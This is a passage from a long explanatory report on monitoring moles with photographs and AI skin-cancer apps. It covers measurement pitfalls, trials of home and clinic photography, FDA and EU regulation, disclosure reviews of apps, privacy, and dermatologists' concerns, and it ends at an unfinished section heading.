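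Harmless moles change too. *Evaluation of dynamic dermoscopic features of melanoma and benign naevi* (Nguyen, Doolan and colleagues, 2023) compared 89 melanomas with 48 benign moles that an Australian clinic had monitored. 87% of the melanomas had changed in size, as had 83% of the benign moles, according to *Implementation of Total Body Photography for Skin Cancer Early Detection*, a review by Hussain, Ansah-Sasraku and colleagues (2026). Doctors had removed all 48 benign moles, many probably because they had changed, so ordinary moles must change less often. The kind of change was a better sign of melanoma than the amount. Melanomas tended to change unevenly and benign moles evenly, and new colours and new blood vessels also pointed to melanoma.

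Most new spots are harmless too. In *The long-term evolution of melanocytic nevi among high-risk adults*, 106 patients, who were 40 on average at the start, gained 2.6 moles each over about 16 years. Hussain and colleagues also list a study of 309 patients at an Australian dermatology practice, which recorded 277 new pigmented lesions and 19 melanomas for every 1,000 people followed for a year. Even if all the melanomas had started as new spots, they would have made up only 7% of them.

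Most melanomas start as new spots. *A meta-analysis of nevus-associated melanoma* (Pampena, Kyrgidis and colleagues, 2017) pooled 38 studies and found that 70.9% did, somewhat below the Skin Cancer Foundation's estimate of 80%. These melanomas were also 0.39 mm thicker on average than those that arose from an existing mole, so close-ups of existing moles miss the more common and more dangerous group.

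Some melanomas also grow too fast for occasional photographs to catch early. In *Patient-identified early clinical warning signs of nodular melanoma*, one patient recalled a spot growing from 0.5 cm to 2 cm in four weeks, and another recalled one turning from brown to black in two weeks. Others described slow changes over several years. People often misremember dates, but if these accounts are roughly right, someone who takes photographs twice a year could develop a large tumour between sets.

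### From two photographs to a measured change

Tracking starts with baseline photos, ideally of the whole body, because you can only tell that a spot is new if an earlier photo shows clear skin there. Researchers in Queensland use a machine with 92 cameras that photograph the body at the same time. *Skin cancer excisions and histopathology outcomes when following a contemporary population-based cohort* explains that this lets clinicians compare photos of a lesion taken from the same angles and in the same light. Even this machine does not capture the hairy scalp, the soles of the feet or skin under underwear.

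A home user has to recreate the framing and lighting by hand, and small differences matter. Suppose someone photographs a 5 mm mole from 25 cm away, then again three months later from 20 cm. The mole has not changed, but an object's size in a picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera:

5 mm × 25 / 20 = 6.25 mm

If the user or the software assumes that the distance was the same, the mole seems to have grown a quarter wider, passing the 6 mm mark in the ABCDE checklist, and its area seems to have grown by 56%. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a mole that had grown from 5 mm to 6.25 mm would look unchanged in a picture taken from about 31 cm.

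Including a coin in the photo solves most of this problem, because the coin and the mole are enlarged by the same proportion. The table is based on a one-euro coin, which is 23.25 mm wide.

| | First picture, 25 cm | Second picture, 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Width of mole in picture | 100 pixels | 125 pixels |
| Width of coin in picture | 465 pixels | 581 pixels |
| Mole size, ignoring distance | 5 mm | 6.25 mm |
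| Mole size, measured against coin | 5 mm | 5 mm |

A coin used for scale has to lie flat beside the mole. If the coin in the second picture is 1 cm closer to the camera than the mole is, a 5 mm mole measures 4.75 mm. The coin also doesn't automatically correct for a tilted phone. At an angle of 30 degrees, a round 5 mm mole appears 5 mm long but only 4.3 mm wide, so it seems to have become oval.

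The next step is to make sure that both pictures show the same mole, which can be difficult. Janda, Horsham and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of mobile digital teledermoscopy for skin self-examinations in adults*, asked Australians to photograph their own suspicious spots and repeat the pictures after one and two months. In the one-month set, 48 of the 571 lesions were the wrong ones, and a dermatologist saw a real change in only 25. Anyone who overlooked the mix-ups might have counted 73 changes, about two-thirds of them false.

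Software can then align the two pictures. *Artificial Intelligence Smartphone Application for Detection of Simulated Skin Changes* (Lladó Grove, Reedtz and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Danish app called SCAI does this. The app turns the first picture into an on-screen template that guides the user's position for the second, and the phone's motion sensor helps to reproduce the angle. The software removes the background, corrects for differences in posture with a three-dimensional model, evens out the colours and matches the pictures pixel by pixel before it looks for differences.

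The last step is to decide which differences matter. According to HealthDay's *Peripheral globules related lesion dynamics predict outcomes in melanocytic nevi*, moles that darkened had about six times the odds of a clinically significant histology result. Each extra 0.1 mm² of growth per month raised the odds by 15%. At that rate, a 5 mm mole would widen by less than 0.1 mm in six months, too little to measure reliably with a hand-held phone. The 5 cm change in camera distance in the example above would make the mole appear to grow by 11 mm², and a dimmer bulb can make any mole look darker. Phone pictures are better suited to catching obvious changes than to measuring slow growth.

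### Four ways to compare pictures

The simplest method is a photo diary such as Miiskin, in which users compare the stored pictures themselves. *e-Health Tools for Targeting and Improving Melanoma Screening* (Tyagi, Miller and Cockburn, 2012) describes UMSkinCheck, which guided users through a full-body survey, tracked individual lesions and let users schedule reminders. MoleMapper, a research app launched in 2015, estimated a mole's size by comparing it with a coin or similar object and let people share their measurements with scientists. Miiskin was still available in mid-2026, but it is unclear whether UMSkinCheck and MoleMapper are. A diary may need to last for decades, so users should keep copies of their pictures outside the app.

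The SCAI app compares two pictures of a body part and draws red rings around possible new spots, so users rely less on their own eyes to find them. It doesn't judge whether the spots are dangerous. Lladó Grove and colleagues tested it on 24 healthy volunteers with light to medium skin. They photographed each person's back and lower legs, stuck on eight 3 mm paper dots in black, brown or red, and took the pictures again. The app found 172 of the 187 dots they could analyse, a sensitivity of 92.0%. It also drew 281 rings where there was no dot, so 38% of its rings were correct.

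The test conditions were close to ideal. One operator took every picture with the same iPhone under a fixed light, and the skin had no time to tan or age between pictures. The app still found only 85.3% of the dots on the legs, compared with 98.9% on the back, partly because the camera was farther from the legs, so each dot covered fewer pixels. One of the researchers works for the app's maker and owns shares in it.

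False rings would be a bigger problem at home, where most comparisons would contain no new mole. The volunteers had about 12 false rings each. If that rate held and a user gained one new mole every six years, as the high-risk adults did, yearly comparisons would produce roughly 75 false rings for each new mole. The pilot also does not show whether the app can find a real melanoma, which, unlike a paper dot, may have a faint or uneven edge.

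To measure change automatically, software must find the same lesion in the old and new pictures, outline it and calculate how its size, shape or colour has changed. *Artificial intelligence in three-dimensional total-body photography for skin cancer surveillance* (Lew, Sim and Chan, 2026) lists this kind of tracking among the uses of AI with whole-body photographs in clinics. Cameras at fixed distances avoid many of the errors that a hand-held phone introduces.

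When specialists compare dermoscopy images over time, they can see details that an ordinary phone photo doesn't show. Nguyen and colleagues linked melanoma to changes such as uneven growth of the fine network of pigment and new shiny white structures, which a user could not reliably see without a dermoscope. The method's success in clinics is therefore weak evidence that keeping a photo diary helps.

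### Trials of checking at home

Tyagi and colleagues reviewed mole-tracking and reminder apps in 2012 and found no studies of whether the apps worked. Walter and colleagues later tested one in the trial described earlier. Its monthly reminders made no significant difference to how often people consulted their doctor, and users had to judge any changes themselves. *Protocol for the melatools skin self-monitoring trial* shows that the comparison group also saw a nurse and received written advice on detecting skin cancer. The trial therefore tested what an app adds to good advice, and people who have had no advice might gain more.

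Digital programs can at least get people to check their skin. Manne, Heckman and colleagues report in *A Digital Intervention to Improve Skin Self-Examination Among Survivors of Melanoma* (2024) that an earlier version of their website increased self-examination among melanoma survivors, fewer than a quarter of whom normally check their skin. More checking could plausibly lead to earlier diagnosis, but an increase in checking doesn't prove that it does.

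In their trial, Janda and colleagues measured what people found when checking their own skin. They recruited 234 adults at high risk of skin cancer and randomly gave about half of them a dermoscope that attaches to an iPhone. This group photographed worrying spots at the start and after one and two months, and a dermatologist judged the pictures remotely. The other group checked their skin with the naked eye and marked spots on a drawing of the body. The same dermatologist then examined the 199 people who came to a final appointment.

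People with the lens picked out 50 of the 67 cancers and premalignant lesions in their group (75%), while people without it picked out 53 of 60 (88%). The difference was barely statistically significant. Specificity was similar, at 87% and 89%. The lens may have made checking more laborious, since 70% of people with the lens examined their whole body, compared with 84% of those without it.

Of the 17 lesions that people with the lens missed, 16 were basal cell carcinomas or actinic keratoses. The dermatologist diagnosed only three melanomas in the whole trial, so the results give almost no evidence about whether photographs help people find melanoma. The trial's reference standard was the dermatologist's examination, not histology. The good result for naked-eye checks may not apply to everyone, because the volunteers were motivated and mostly well educated, and had received instructions with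 example pictures.

The results may be better when patients have already had a melanoma and a specialist responds quickly. *Perspectives and Experiences of Patient-Led Melanoma Surveillance Using Digital Technologies* describes the Australian MEL-SELF pilot, in which 100 such patients received either their usual check-ups alone or those check-ups plus a phone dermoscope and instructions. Patients chose and photographed the spots, and dermatologists judged them. Doctors diagnosed a new or returning melanoma before a routine visit in five of the 49 patients with the dermoscope and none of the 51 others. The numbers are small, and the extra diagnoses may be due more to the dermatologists than to the photographs. A larger trial is under way, but Medcalf, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of Participants Screened and Randomized to the Melanoma Self Surveillance Trial*, describe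 only who joined it. No results on melanomas appear to have been published by early December 2026.

### Whole-body photographs in the clinic

Professionals with far better equipment have not clearly shown a benefit either. In a trial in Brisbane, H. Peter Soyer and his colleagues randomly assigned 314 adults at high risk of melanoma to usual care, either alone or with three-dimensional whole-body photographs and dermoscopy every six months. A senior dermatologist reviewed the images remotely and referred suspicious lesions to the patient's own doctor. The table shows first-year results per 100 people, converted from figures in HealthDay's *Adding 3D total body photography to usual care* (2025).

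| | Photography added | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas diagnosed | 8 | 16 |
| Keratinocyte cancers diagnosed | 86 | 42 |
| Benign lesions removed | 201 | 139 |

The difference in melanomas could be due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. Soyer and Janda (2025) argue that photography did not make removals less accurate, because the ratio of benign to malignant removals was the same in both groups. The first-year figures roughly support this, with 2.1 benign removals per cancer with photography and 2.4 without it. But for each melanoma, doctors removed about 25 benign lesions with photography and 9 without it. Soyer and Janda attribute the extra keratinocyte cancers partly to the number of professionals looking at each patient. If they are right, comparing photographs over time may have contributed little.

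Practical Dermatology reports that care cost an average of $1,708 per person with photography and $763 without it, with almost no difference in quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length and quality of life. The patients were already having regular skin checks, so the trial cannot show how photography would affect people who don't have regular checks.

Studies without random allocation look more encouraging. Hussain and colleagues list an American cancer centre where comparison with earlier photographs prompted 168 of 275 biopsies. The biopsies found 12 melanomas, nine of them on previously clear skin. In the German study, special imaging visits led to 61 removals, 16 of them melanomas, while routine care of the same high-risk patients led to 195 removals, 7 of them melanomas. But doctors at the imaging visits also used dermoscopy and a microscope that examines living skin,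 and only five of the 61 removals were mainly due to a change in the whole-body photographs.

*Study protocol for a randomised controlled trial* (Yan, Cust and colleagues, 2023) describes another Australian trial, which is testing surveillance photography in people at high or very high risk. Veeva's *Melanoma Surveillance Photography (MSP) to Improve Early Detection of Melanoma* lists the trial as active but no longer recruiting, and gives no results.

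### When is it safe to wait for the next picture?

"Monitor this spot" can be sound advice from a doctor who has examined the spot through a dermoscope, found too little reason to remove it and arranged to see it again. An app usually gives the same advice without such an examination or a planned follow-up. The advice can also cause delay, because the first photo can't show a change until the user takes another to compare with it. Someone who already suspects a melanoma but waits for a second photo to show a change loses a month if they take photos monthly, or six months if they take them every six months.

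A follow-up picture that shows no change does not rule out melanoma either. *Clinical Perspective of 3D Total Body Photography for Early Detection and Screening* describes a 50-year-old woman, previously treated for several melanomas, with a harmless-looking mole on her thigh. It had not changed after four months, but by nine months it had darkened and grown unevenly. Histology showed a severely abnormal mole with features of melanoma in situ. Her doctors caught it because she came back a third time, but a home user reassured by the second picture might not take another.

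Tyagi and colleagues worried that such tools could give people a false sense of security. In the trial by Walter and colleagues, people with the app did not consult their doctor significantly less often, which is somewhat reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare, dangerous delays.

No trial appears to have compared different intervals between home photographs. Walter and colleagues and Janda and colleagues used monthly checks, while the registry entry for MEL-SELF, Veeva's *Patient led surveillance compared to clinician led surveillance*, describes reminders every two months. Clinics often wait longer. The Medical Republic's *Total body photography for melanoma doesn't hit the spot* cites Australian advice that people at increased risk have a full skin check by a professional every six months. For someone with no worrying spot, a picture every one to three months is reasonable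 but unproven. Comparing each new picture with the oldest as well as the previous one helps reveal slow growth, because a mole that widens by 2% a month looks the same from one month to the next but is 27% wider after a year.

No one has established how much growth in a phone picture should prompt a visit to a doctor. Evidence from clinics suggests that uneven growth, darkening and new colours matter more than size alone. Any of those three changes is a reason to see a doctor, as is a new spot that keeps growing or looks unlike the person's other moles. If a mole only looks slightly larger, the user can retake the picture the same day with a coin beside it, and make an appointment if the difference remains. A spot that visibly grows within weeks needs an appointment straight away, even if there is no earlier picture for comparison.

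People who go to a doctor should bring their photographs. In the Brisbane trial, the patients' own doctors never received the images they needed to track changes, which Soyer and Janda list as one of the study's limitations.

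## What must an app prove before it is sold?

How much a maker must prove depends mainly on what it says its app is for. In the European Union, a new app that rates cancer risk needs an outside check before it goes on sale, but the law sets no minimum accuracy. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise such an app before it is sold. As of early December 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any for the public, yet Americans can download many of them.

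### What the maker says it is for

In both American and European law, whether a product is a medical device depends on its intended use, so a phone's camera does not become one just because people photograph their moles with it. American law counts a product as a medical device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease", or in treating or preventing it. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) quotes this definition and applies it to software. European law relies on the "intended purpose", which the maker sets out in its instructions and advertising.

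FDA clearly oversees risk-rating apps, because its list of the software it oversees includes programs that analyse a picture of a skin lesion and give the user an assessment of its risk. An app still belongs in this category if it says the result is "not a diagnosis". SkinVision uses that wording, and its app is a medical device in Europe. Freeman and colleagues see such disclaimers as an attempt to evade responsibility for any harm to users.

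A photo diary usually has fewer requirements to meet. FDA's *Step 7*, part of an online guide for developers, says the agency probably won't enforce device rules for software that only helps patients record pictures of lesions and send them to a clinician. The maker then doesn't have to apply for review or register the software, according to FDA's *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*. That changes if the software analyses the pictures and gives the user a result to use in diagnosis. FDA may therefore not enforce the rules for a diary that shows two photographs side by side, but it probably would if the diary also labelled the change suspicious.

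General chatbots are the hardest to classify. When someone uploads a photo of a mole and asks whether it is cancer, the chatbot does much the same job as a risk-rating app. But its maker offers it for almost any purpose and may tell users not to rely on it for diagnosis. The mole-checking function would probably count as a device if the company advertised it, but probably not if the company merely let people upload photos.

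Whether a product needs approval can therefore depend more on "information only" wording than on how people use it. An app and a chatbot could both wrongly give the same person the all-clear, even though only the app's maker had to seek approval. Regulators can also consider a company's advertising and what the software does, so the wording does not guarantee an exemption. But no regulator appears to have settled how this applies to a general assistant that comments on skin photographs.

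### The United States

An FDA spokesperson told The Hospitalist in July 2023 that the agency had not yet allowed any consumer app for detecting skin cancer onto the market. SkinVision was still preparing for its American trial in March 2026, and the FDA does not appear to have authorised any rival app.

The FDA did relax its rules for doctors' devices that month. It moved two types of skin-lesion device from class III, which requires full premarket approval, to class II, where a maker can usually get clearance by showing that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. One type analyses images taken at several wavelengths of light, and the other measures the skin's electrical resistance.

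FDA still requires the device to flag at least 90% of lesions with a high potential to spread, such as melanomas, unless the maker can justify a lower figure. The maker must show that doctors who use the device judge lesions more accurately than doctors who don't. It must also test the device across ages, body sites and skin types, and the label must identify any groups for whom it may work less well. After release, the maker must collect more data unless FDA decides the earlier evidence is enough.

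One commenter wanted FDA to require that the lower end of the confidence interval exceed 90%. FDA did not adopt that condition, which would be much harder to meet. SkinVision's best published result for melanoma, 92.8%, would fail it because the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is about 87%.

FDA clearance for use by doctors does not cover home use, because FDA judges a device for a particular user and task. The devices cleared for doctors are available only on prescription, for use by doctors trained in skin cancer who have already found a suspicious lesion. FDA explicitly excludes use by the public and use for general screening or triage. It argues that choosing suitable lesions takes a trained clinician, and the accuracy tests depend on that choice.

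FDA made a similar point in draft guidance in 2023, using a hypothetical skin tool for primary care. The Hospitalist reports that the maker could extend some uses to smartphones without a new application as long as clinicians remained the users. Offering the tool to patients would require a new application because it could create "many new, unconsidered risks". In 2022, FDA's outside advisers had recommended that accuracy requirements differ for dermatologists, primary care doctors and lay users, and be higher for software that works alone. The agency does not appear to have set an accuracy figure for lay users.

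FDA also revised two guidance documents on health software in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that it did so without seeking public comment and that its commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Lawyers disagree about how much changed. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the activity a significant shift, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation.

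Covington's view seems more accurate for skin-cancer apps. One of the two documents, which FDA replaced again on 29 January, explains which decision-support software falls outside device law. But Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA Continues to Ease Regulatory Hurdles for Wearable Health Products* points out that this exemption doesn't cover software that analyses a medical image. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, describes decision support for patients as "generally device territory". The other document concerns low-risk wellness products, and a program that rates a mole's cancer risk is hard to present as one.

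The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against an app's false advertising even if the FDA has not. In 2015 it brought cases against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective for deceptively claiming that the apps accurately analysed melanoma risk. The resulting orders barred such claims unless tests on people supported them. Both apps have left the market.

The studies that Freeman and colleagues reviewed show why the claims were a problem. MelApp's sensitivity ranged from 25% to 50%. Mole Detective's moderate rating was "symptoms of melanoma", and the app advised users who received it to monitor the spot and schedule an annual dermatology appointment. A user with melanoma could have followed that advice and waited months. The cases show that the FTC can remove an app, but only after people have used it.

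### From self-certification to outside checks in Europe

A CE mark is a maker's declaration that its product meets the EU's requirements. Under the old Medical Device Directive, skin apps generally fell into class I, the lowest risk class, and makers could apply the mark without an independent inspection. SkinVision's app and Google's DermAssist both had class I marks, according to *Advances in melanoma*.

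The Medical Device Regulation replaced the directive in May 2021. It puts software that informs a diagnosis in at least class IIa, so the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices. Software belongs in a higher class if decisions based on it could cause serious harm, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

SkinVision's app received a class IIa certificate in 2025. The company's announcement, SkinVision (2025), calls this "the highest medical device standard", which is wrong, because classes IIb and III rank above it. Two other skin-cancer products have higher classes:

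| Product | EU class | Intended user | Stated role |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkinVision | IIa | The public | Indicates low or high risk |
| DermaSensor | IIb | Qualified professionals | Helps them evaluate suspicious lesions |
| DERM Zero | III | Healthcare providers | Clears or flags lesions without a clinician's review |

DermaSensor, a handheld device, received its CE mark in June 2026, according to HospiMedica's *Handheld AI Device for Point-of-Care Skin Lesion Assessment Receives CE Mark* (2026). SkinVision, the product for untrained users, is in the lowest of the three classes, probably because it is described as offering only an indication, while DERM Zero can discharge a patient. But someone who stays at home after a low rating has, in practice, been discharged too. The difference in class reflects the makers' descriptions more closely than the possible harm from a missed melanoma.

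Some apps certified by their own makers may still be legally on sale. The European Commission says the transition to the new rules ends in December 2027 or December 2028, depending on the device's class and certain conditions. The EU extended the deadline partly because notified bodies lacked the capacity to certify every product in time.

The EU's AI Act will add requirements for AI in medical devices that a notified body must assess, including rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to August 2028, so they did not yet bind skin apps in December 2026.

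The UK has its own rules, based on the old EU directives, and still accepts CE-marked devices. NICE's *Regulatory information* reports that the British regulator thought SkinVision's former class I mark might not be enough. The regulator wanted the app in class IIa because a missed diagnosis posed a moderate risk, and the app has since reached that class in the EU. The same technology can be classed differently under different national rules. Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification* lists DERM, the system behind DERM Zero, as class III in the EU but class IIa in the UK.

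### What a CE mark proves

For a class IIa app, the mark means that a notified body has accepted the maker's evidence and quality controls for the stated purpose. A four-digit number beside the mark identifies that body. A class I app normally has no number because only its maker has assessed it.

The mark does not guarantee that an app catches a certain share of cancers. Sangers, Kittler and colleagues (2023), in *Position statement of the EADV Artificial Intelligence (AI) Task Force*, point out that Europe has no clear standard for sensitivity or specificity, whether the user is a consumer or a doctor. They worry that a maker can satisfy the rules by testing its app on old pictures, or on a new set tailored to the app. They want makers to test apps on new cases in the setting where people will use them.

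A CE mark also does not show that offering the app leads to earlier treatment or fewer deaths. SkinVision has its certificate even though neither of the large Dutch studies convincingly showed that the app finds more cancers.

A high class doesn't fill all of these gaps either. In its announcement of DERM Zero, Skin Analytics cites more than 230,000 patients assessed with DERM in British hospitals, but gives no sensitivity for ordinary smartphone photographs. DERM's hospital record is based on dermoscopic images, so it cannot establish how well the new version works without a dermoscope. The notified body may have seen better evidence, but patients cannot judge it unless the company publishes it.

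### What the apps on sale disclose

Two reviews have examined what app makers tell the public. For the first, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2024, researchers searched the American app stores for skin apps with AI features. For the second, published in July 2026, the AI Task Force of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology (EADV) searched stores across 44 European countries. The table combines figures from AJMC's *AI Dermatology Mobile Apps Have Critical Efficacy, Safety Gaps, Review Says* (2024) and Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Finds Major Safety and Transparency Gaps* (2026).

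| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | 41 AI skin apps, 14 of them for detecting cancer | 38 AI skin-cancer apps |
| Latest search | November–December 2023 | May 2026 |
| Evidence | 5 apps had a peer-reviewed paper | 32% disclosed the extent of clinical validation |
| Training data | 59% gave no information on datasets | 21% described including diverse skin tones |
| Dermatologists' involvement | 39% reported it | 42% reported involving different professions, including dermatologists |
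| Monitoring after release | No figure | 8% described it |

For about 12 of the 38 apps in the European review, the makers disclosed how far they had validated the app. They described diverse skin tones in the training data for eight apps and monitoring after release for three. For only five apps (13%), they addressed whether performance was comparable across groups of patients and devices.

These figures measure what developers disclosed. A company may have run a good study and not mentioned it on its website, and most developers did not answer the task force's requests for documents. The task force also graded the apps against its own recommendations. Still, a user choosing an app sees only what the maker discloses. Someone with dark skin would have found no information about skin tones in the training data for about 30 of the 38 apps.

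The two reviews cannot show whether the market has improved, because they covered different kinds of app in different countries, but the newest apps give little reason for optimism. Dermatology Times reports that the task force found 17 additional AI skin-cancer apps in its 2026 search, and only one was linked to peer-reviewed evidence. In the 2024 review, none of the ten apps that claimed to diagnose had a scientific publication to support the claim.

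Approval was rare too. Two of the 14 European apps in the American review had EU approval, and only two of the 14 based in the United States disclosed to users that they lacked FDA approval. The European review found that 2% of apps reported a CE mark, but that figure covers all 420 skin apps in the wider search, including educational guides that may not need the mark.

### Stores, updates and vanished apps

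Sangers and colleagues recommend that app stores in Europe refuse risk-rating apps that lack a valid certificate. They also recommend regular searches for uncertified apps, starting with the most downloaded. In 2023 they knew of no diagnostic skin app that authorities had banned from the European market for lacking proper certification. In the United States, the FDA generally does not treat a company that only distributes apps as a device manufacturer, so device law puts little pressure on app stores.

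Before checking for a certificate, an app store must decide whether the app needs one. A maker can call its product a "skin scanner", leave cancer out of the title and describe the result as educational. A store that searched only for the word "melanoma" would miss it. It would be better to ask developers whether their software analyses photographs of lesions and gives advice, because an app's function is harder to disguise than its description.

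Even an accurate certificate or a good study can go out of date. Freeman and colleagues reviewed tests of six named apps, but only two were known to be available when they published in 2020. Two had left the market after the FTC's investigations, and two could no longer be found. Other studies did not name the apps they tested, so nobody could use their results to choose an app. None of the studies specified the version of the algorithm, so even people who found the same app in a store could not tell whether the results applied to it.

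For doctors' devices, the FDA expects that changes to an AI algorithm would likely need a new clearance, unless the maker has already agreed on a plan with the agency that describes those changes in advance. A similar arrangement would suit consumer apps, especially if makers also had to publish which version each accuracy figure came from. It would be much harder to apply to general chatbots, whose makers change them for many reasons unrelated to skin.

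### What happens to the photographs

A picture of a mole can show a face, a tattoo or another identifying feature, and it becomes more sensitive when the app attaches a name and a cancer risk to it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to protect such data and have a lawful basis for using it. In the United States, the main health-privacy law generally applies to doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it may not cover an app that people download themselves.

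Many makers explain little about what they do with users' pictures. In the 2024 review, the makers of 16 of the 41 apps said they stored images, 12 said they did not, and the other 13 apparently did not say. Twelve used images for research or further development, while 19 gave no details of how they used them. Dermatology Times reports that 87% of the apps in the 2026 review provided some information on privacy, but only 37% described asking for consent to commercial use. Users can therefore tell little from the presence of a privacy policy about whether the company may sell or reuse their photographs.

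Sangers and colleagues recommend that makers encrypt the data, keep as little of it as possible and get explicit consent before making money from it. They also warn that companies may reuse pictures to improve their software without users realising.

That reuse can benefit later users, because home photographs with confirmed diagnoses are among the best material for training and testing an app. The makers of the Oregon research app MoleMapper hoped that users would supply them, but many did not want researchers to use their images, and others never sent their biopsy results. Sancy Leachman, a dermatologist who worked on the project, told The Hospitalist that a diagnostic app would need at least hundreds of thousands of cases with confirmed results. By 2021 the team had concluded that it could not build even an app for deciding who needed to be seen quickly. Stricter consent rules could make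 such collections even smaller, but people are also less likely to share their results with an app they distrust. If an app asked separately for permission to rate a picture and to keep it for research, people could at least use the app without contributing to its development.

### How strict should the rules be?

The argument for strict rules is that users cannot check the product themselves. A good app store rating can come from people whose moles were harmless anyway. The ten apps in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* test varied widely in accuracy, and a regulator could have required that test before release. False alarms also cost money and take up appointments, at the expense of people who never chose to use the app.

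Justin Ko, a Stanford dermatologist, told The Hospitalist that "there is harm in not moving forward as well". People who cannot get a specialist appointment may benefit from an imperfect tool. The FDA used a similar argument when it relaxed the rules for doctors' devices, expecting the change to bring more of them to market. Most of its advisers had not thought enough was known to set suitable safeguards, and several wanted more evidence from everyday use. The FDA decided that the existing data were sufficient, partly because trained doctors would use the devices only as an aid. That reasoning offers little support for relaxing the rules on home use.

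Proof can be very expensive. Suppose an app flags 95% of melanomas and a regulator wants the whole 95% confidence interval to stay above 90%. The maker would need about 140 melanomas. In the Dutch SPOT trial, about 0.3% of participants had a melanoma within a year, so finding 140 among similar people would take:

140 / 0.003 ≈ 47,000 participants

Few new companies could afford to follow that many people before selling anything. A maker could test a few hundred clinic patients much sooner, but that would leave home use untested.

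A staged approval could reduce this conflict. A regulator could first require a clinic test with enough melanomas and a smaller home test of whether people can use the app properly. It could then allow limited sale on condition that the maker follows up users, including those given low risk ratings. If the results were poor or the maker never provided them, the regulator could withdraw the app. An app as widely used as SkinVision could reach 47,000 people quickly, but persuading them to report their diagnoses would be difficult, as the MoleMapper team found. Links to cancer registries, with users' consent, would work better than questionnaires.

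Strict approval rules also achieve little if nobody enforces them. SkinVision, the most thoroughly studied consumer app, is still waiting for permission to enter the American market, while apps with no published evidence are already in American app stores. Removing those apps would protect users without making it harder for a company with good evidence to sell a better one.

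## What worries doctors, and how would they have the tools used?

Many doctors accept that AI can help find skin cancer but don't want patients to rely on it alone at home. The most detailed account of their reasons comes from the Netherlands, where about 30% of adults can get a skin-cancer app free through their health insurer. For *Mobile health apps for skin cancer triage in the general population*, Sangers, Wakkee and colleagues (2025) held six online focus groups with 16 dermatologists and 17 GPs.

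Thirty-one of the 33 doctors saw AI as an addition to skin-cancer care. Fourteen dermatologists were familiar with AI for checking skin lesions, but only six GPs were. The group was too small to show how common each opinion is among doctors. The participants also met during the COVID-19 restrictions, before anyone knew the results of the SPOT trial.

The doctors worried that wrong ratings would falsely reassure some people and frighten others, and that people with dark skin or poor digital skills would benefit less. They also feared that GPs would lose control over referrals, and would become worse at recognising skin cancer if an app sorted out most spots first. But they thought an app could raise awareness, let people check a spot when the practice was closed, and send very suspicious lesions straight to a dermatologist. One GP expected an app to create more work but said "that's fine",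 because doctors would see possible cancers sooner.

Before endorsing an app, the doctors wanted independent tests on people like its intended users, though they could not agree on how accurate it had to be. They wanted it to advise on whether to see a doctor rather than name a disease. They also asked for data security, a design that suits people of different ages and abilities, a say in how the app is introduced, and clear rules on liability. Sangers and colleagues conclude that current practice largely fails to meet these conditions.

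### In the consulting room

A patient may arrive with **a high-risk rating for a spot the GP considers harmless**. One GP in the focus groups feared having to write a referral "because that's what the patient wants". A dermatologist had already seen referral letters that mentioned the app's rating but gave little sign of the GP's own opinion. These are individual accounts, and nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

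Neither the app nor the GP is reliable enough to win every disagreement. Suppose 3% of the spots an app flags are cancers, as in the earlier example with 1% prevalence. Suppose also that the GP recognises 60% of cancers and 80% of harmless lesions, and that the GP's errors are unrelated to the app's. If the GP judges a flagged spot harmless, the chance that it is cancer is:

(0.03 × 0.4) / (0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.8) ≈ 1.5%

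The GP's opinion halves the risk, but referring every such patient would mean about 65 referrals for each cancer found. A GP trained in dermoscopy should do better. Ignoring the app completely would also be a mistake. In the Dutch pilot, *Artificial intelligence in mobile health for skin cancer diagnostics at home*, one GP referred a patient with a premalignant lesion because of the app's rating.

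Doctors also expect **pressure from patients to remove harmless moles**. Sancy Leachman told The Hospitalist in 2023 that too many false positives would expose people to needless biopsies. In both large Dutch studies, doctors treated more benign lesions among people with the app, which supports part of this concern. But insurance claims don't record whether the patient insisted on treatment or the doctor also became suspicious, so the expectation of patient pressure is based on professional judgement.

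**Longer queues** could delay care for people with cancer. In *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer*, the British Association of Dermatologists (2025) reports that urgent skin-cancer referrals had risen by 170% in ten years and that only 6% led to a cancer diagnosis. It attributes the rise to more skin cancer, not to apps.

How much apps add to the queue depends on how many people use them. In the Dutch insurance study, about 800 more users had a claim for a benign lesion than expected from the non-users' rate. That is a small number for an insurer that had offered the app to 2.2 million people. If 500,000 of them had used it with the same effect, the number would have been about 21,000. No study appears to have shown that app users' visits delayed anyone's cancer treatment.

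One dermatologist in the focus groups said the biggest problem was that **nobody examines the rest of the skin**. Marie-Aleth Richard, a board member of the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology, makes the same point in Clinical Services Journal's *Consumer apps failing to correctly detect skin cancers*. This limitation follows from how the apps work, but there is less evidence that using one makes people check less thoroughly. In the Australian trial by Janda and colleagues, people with a phone lens were less likely to examine their whole body than people without one, but the lens came without AI. Seeing a doctor solves the problem only if the doctor examines more than the photographed spot.

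**Responsibility after a false all-clear** is a legal question that accuracy studies cannot settle. One GP thought the app would be partly liable if a patient used it alone, but the doctor would be entirely liable if they used it as a professional tool and saw the lesion. Cases in between are harder, such as when a GP recommends an app or a remote dermatologist confirms its mistake. Sangers and colleagues say that doctors' liability for an app's wrong advice remains unclear in many countries.

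### What prominent dermatologists advise

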